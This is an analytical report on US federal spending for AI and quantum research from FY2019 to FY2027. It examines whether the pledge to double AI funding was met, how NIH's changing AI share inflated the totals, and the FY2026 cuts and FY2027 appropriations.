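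NSF reviews institutes to decide whether to renew their funding. In June 2025, it scheduled a three-day panel to assess the progress of TILOS, the optimization institute in San Diego, and consider further funding, according to PolicyRisk's *NSF Judges AI Institute's Funding Renewal Fate* (2025). Outside experts take part in renewal reviews, and NSF may give them an institute's annual evaluation reports, according to Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026). Granted sells grant-writing software, and its article wrongly places AI4OPT among the original seven institutes, so its account of the rules deserves some caution.

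### No new competition

Teams outside the network currently have no way to join. The most recent call for proposals, issued in 2023, covered awards for FY2024 and FY2025. In September 2026, NSF's program page listed no upcoming deadlines, according to Granted.

NSF has started other AI programs instead, including one that offers $100 million for state and regional hubs to give researchers access to computing power and data. NSF presented it as a response to a July 2026 report by Kratsios, now the director of OSTP. The hubs address a different shortage than the institutes were meant to fix, since they supply equipment and the institutes mostly pay for people.

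The institutes still appear on NSF's main AI page, which is now titled *Super Intelligence* because of an executive order. But NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) has no section named for them, though it has sections for AI, as a "Frontier Initiative", and for research centers in general. NITRD's May 2026 report describes the institutes as important but has no budget table for them, so NITRD's yearly figures for them stop at the FY2025 request.

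## What was spent, 2019 to 2026

OSTP answered the Industries of the Future Act with an interim report on May 5, 2021 and a full one in April 2022, when FY2022 was already half over. In the full report, OSTP gave these figures, in millions of dollars:

| | FY2019 actual | FY2020 actual | FY2021 estimate | FY2022 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-defense AI | 1,115 | 1,437 | 1,539 | 1,670 |
| Quantum | 449 | 672 | 793 | 877 |

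OSTP reported a 63 percent increase over FY2019 for the two fields combined and called it "well above the norm for most R&D investments". AI rose 50 percent and quantum science 95 percent, so neither doubled. The last column shows only what President Biden had requested, although Congress had already passed the FY2022 appropriations in March.

OSTP also changed the baseline between its two reports, from Trump's FY2020 request in the interim report to actual FY2019 spending in the full report. The change made doubling harder, because the request would have cut spending below its FY2019 level. Trump requested $973.5 million for AI, a 13 percent cut, and his quantum request was a 3 percent cut. Some of the gap for AI may come from better counting, since agencies had more practice at finding AI projects by the time they compiled the FY2019 total.

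### The final figures for FY2022

NITRD's supplement to the FY2024 budget lists final FY2022 spending on AI research as $2,914.1 million. Without DARPA and the rest of the Defense Department, which NITRD had left out of its count when Trump made the pledge, the total was about $2,113 million. Comparing the full figure with the official baseline would make AI spending appear to have tripled.

The table tests this amount against three baselines. For quantum science it uses the $877 million request.

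| Baseline | AI baseline | AI, FY2022 final | Quantum baseline | Quantum, FY2022 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2020 request (official) | $973.5 million | 2.17 times | $435 million | 2.02 times |
| FY2020 enacted (estimate) | $1,118 million | 1.89 times | $579 million | 1.51 times |
| FY2019 actual | $1,115 million | 1.90 times | $449 million | 1.95 times |

AI spending passed the official target of $1,947 million by about $166 million, but it did not double against either of the other baselines. Growth looks even smaller when measured from the final FY2020 figure of $1,426 million, which excludes emergency funding. Spending rose 48 percent from that year to FY2022.

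The quantum request would have beaten the official target by $7 million and missed the other two. A request can't settle whether spending doubled.

### The NIH figure

AI research met the official target because of one agency, the National Institutes of Health. NIH's AI figure for FY2022 more than doubled as NITRD published successive reports:

- $352.2 million in the request
- $548.4 million in the estimate after Congress passed the budget
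- $860.4 million in the final count

The other civilian agencies together reported about $65 million less than Biden had requested for them. If NIH's final figure had matched its request, the total would have been about $1,605 million, which is 1.65 times the official baseline and more than $340 million short of the target.

The way NIH produces its estimates explains much of this. Most of its AI research is in the crosscut, where NIH counts part of each heading, such as large-scale data management, as AI. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2022 Budget* gives the AI share of NIH's data management research as 9.6 percent in FY2020, FY2021 and FY2022. The next year's supplement, from NITRD, gives 17.8 percent for all three years covered. By May 2026 the share had reached 40.3 percent, again for every year in the table. NIH seems to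 measure the share for the latest completed year and assume it will stay the same for the next two.

The $352.2 million came from applying an old percentage to a new budget, so it was probably never a plan for how much AI research to fund. The final figure was based on a much higher percentage.

The percentage may have been higher because scientists with NIH grants were using more AI. Machine learning was spreading quickly through biology and medicine, and a team that had analyzed scans with older statistical methods might have switched to neural networks. Another possible reason is that NIH got better at finding AI in its grants, or used a looser definition of it. NITRD had revised the definitions of most of its categories for the FY2023 supplement, which could have changed how agencies sorted their projects.

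The FY2021 figures suggest that at least some of the growth was relabeling. Between the two supplements, NIH's AI figure for that year rose by $192 million, but its figure for all computing research rose by only $146 million. At least $45 million of the added AI research must therefore have come from work that NIH had already reported under computing. The amount could be much larger. The AI share of data management research also nearly doubled in a single year, which changes in the science alone are unlikely to explain, since many research grants run for several years.

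### Other changes in the count

Other reporting changes had smaller effects, and some lowered the total. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported $17.9 million of AI research for FY2021 in one supplement and none in the next, where all its computing research appears under communication networks. This looks like a filing error. The Energy Department's efficiency and renewables office first estimated $92.2 million of AI research for FY2021 and later reported $29.4 million.

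The Education Department's research arm, the workplace safety institute NIOSH and the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency reported AI research for FY2021 but not for FY2020. Their combined $15 million was less than 1 percent of the FY2021 total.

Supplemental funding, which Congress provided mostly in response to the pandemic, also added little to non-defense AI research. It added $10.6 million in FY2020, about $25 million in FY2021 and $2.2 million in FY2022.

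### How much came from the pledge

FY2021 is the only one of these budgets that came from the Trump administration after it made the pledge. Trump requested a large increase for that year and signed the final bill. Congress passed the FY2020 appropriations two months before he announced the pledge, so the pledge can't explain that year's increase of roughly $310 million over FY2019. Biden requested and signed the FY2022 budget.

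AI spending rose by $328 million that year, to $1,754 million. This was well above the $1,502.5 million in Trump's request, but NIH accounted for $201 million of the rise. Two other agencies had the clearest increases:

- The Office of Science went from $66 million to $140 million. Congress had ordered it to spend at least $100 million on AI, so this was almost certainly a real shift of money.
- NSF went from $592 million to $674 million. Congress had allowed it to spend up to $868 million, and it ended almost $200 million below that limit. NSF also pays for AI education, which NITRD's total leaves out, but that came to only $73.6 million in the FY2022 request.

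The two increases add up to about $155 million, a small part of the $974 million increase that the White House promised. This is probably the best estimate of what the pledge added directly, though some of the money might have come anyway, since Congress had been increasing AI research funding before 2020. The pledge may also have had effects that are harder to measure, such as encouraging NIH to fund more AI projects or to look for them more carefully.

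In FY2022, Biden's first full budget year, the total rose by another $359 million. NIH reported $335 million of that. Spending at the other agencies combined rose by about 2 percent.

### The $10 billion claim

On the act's other goal, $10 billion a year for all the "industries of the future" by FY2025, OSTP replied that spending already exceeded this amount. It added three inventories for the FY2022 request:

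- computing research, including AI: $7,777 million
- quantum science: $877 million
- nanotechnology: $1,975 million

These add up to $10.6 billion, overlaps included. But Congress asked about *civilian* research, and the computing figure includes $1.614 billion from the Defense Department and DARPA. Removing that money brings the total to about $9 billion, which is below the goal even before correcting for double counting.

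OSTP reasonably countered that its table leaves out most biotechnology. Federal agencies spend billions of dollars a year on relevant biology, so a full count would probably have been well over $10 billion. But then the government would have met the goal before Congress set it. Even without biotechnology, the same three inventories came to $8.8 billion in FY2019 and $11.3 billion in FY2020, so the $10 billion goal required almost no change. They reached $13.1 billion in FY2021, when reported nanotechnology spending jumped to $5.1 billion. Emergency funding probably explains most of that jump, since OSTP's nanotechnology figures include supplemental money and cover work on vaccines.

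### Spending after FY2022

The latest figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published in May. The table combines them with figures from the earlier reports and excludes the Defense Department (now called the Department of War), including DARPA. Amounts are rounded and in millions of dollars.

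| Fiscal year | Non-defense AI | NIH | All other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 actual | 1,426 | 324 | 1,102 |
| 2021 actual | 1,754 | 525 | 1,228 |
| 2022 actual | 2,113 | 860 | 1,253 |
| 2024 actual | 3,106 | 1,270 | 1,836 |
| 2025 estimate | 3,337 | 1,265 | 2,072 |
| 2026 request | 2,187 | 748 | 1,439 |

After FY2022, growth was spread more broadly across agencies. NIH's figure kept rising until FY2024, but the other agencies' total, which had barely moved in FY2022, rose 47 percent in two years. The Energy Department, not counting its nuclear weapons agency, went from an estimated $178 million in FY2022 to $408 million in FY2024 and an estimated $560 million in FY2025. Over the same years, NSF grew from an estimated $654 million to $825 million and then $890 million.

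Part of the increase also came from a new agency, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, which does not appear in the earlier tables. It reported $136 million of AI research in FY2024. Supplemental funding was also larger than before, with at least $78 million going to AI at NSF and the Food and Drug Administration that year.

For FY2026, the second Trump administration requested $2.2 billion, about a third less than the FY2025 estimate. The National Science and Technology Council gave a total of $2.8 billion including defense, also a third below the comparable FY2025 estimate, and presented the request as support for the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

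NIH and NSF account for more than three-quarters of the proposed non-defense cut. NIH's AI figure would fall 41 percent, the same as its computing research overall, because NIH again assumed that AI's share of that research would stay constant. The drop is therefore not evidence that NIH had picked out AI projects to cancel.

NSF's core AI research would fall by 25 percent, from $549 million to $412 million, and the rest of its computing research would fall by 70 percent. As in the FY2021 request, the administration favored AI within a shrinking science budget, but this time AI funding would also fall.

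The National Science and Technology Council gave two reasons for the lower figures. The first was that actual spending on high-priority research tends to exceed requests, because agencies receive and fund more proposals in those areas than planned. The second was that agencies were looking for savings.

The first reason has some support in the record. Final AI spending exceeded the request by 46 percent in FY2020, 17 percent in FY2021 and 27 percent in FY2022. But the requests for FY2021, FY2022 and FY2023 were still 34, 9 and 7 percent higher than the enacted estimate for the year before. This request was 34 percent lower, which makes it a proposed cut that the usual gap between requests and spending does not explain.

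The council warned that its FY2026 numbers might not match final spending under the full-year appropriations. Its report contains no estimate of agencies' AI spending under those appropriations, so the $2.2 billion is only what the administration wanted to spend.

### The FY2027 budget

NSF published its FY2027 request on April 3, 2026, and again listed AI and quantum science among its agency-wide investments. Congress has not finished the FY2027 appropriations. *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House approved a stopgap bill on September 1 to keep the government running through December 11, after the midterm elections.

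Senate appropriators, unlike their House counterparts, proposed modest increases for NSF and for science at NASA, McKenzie (2026) reported on November 13 in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. The Senate bill, which also covers OSTP and the Commerce and Justice departments, totals $81.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

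Even a final bill may not settle how much agencies spend. The advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation warned in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that the administration could delay or redirect research money unless Congress adds stronger protections. At the time, negotiators had not agreed on those protections or on the funding levels.

Future tables may also use a different name for the field, because federal documents have called AI "Super Intelligence" since an executive order in September 2026.
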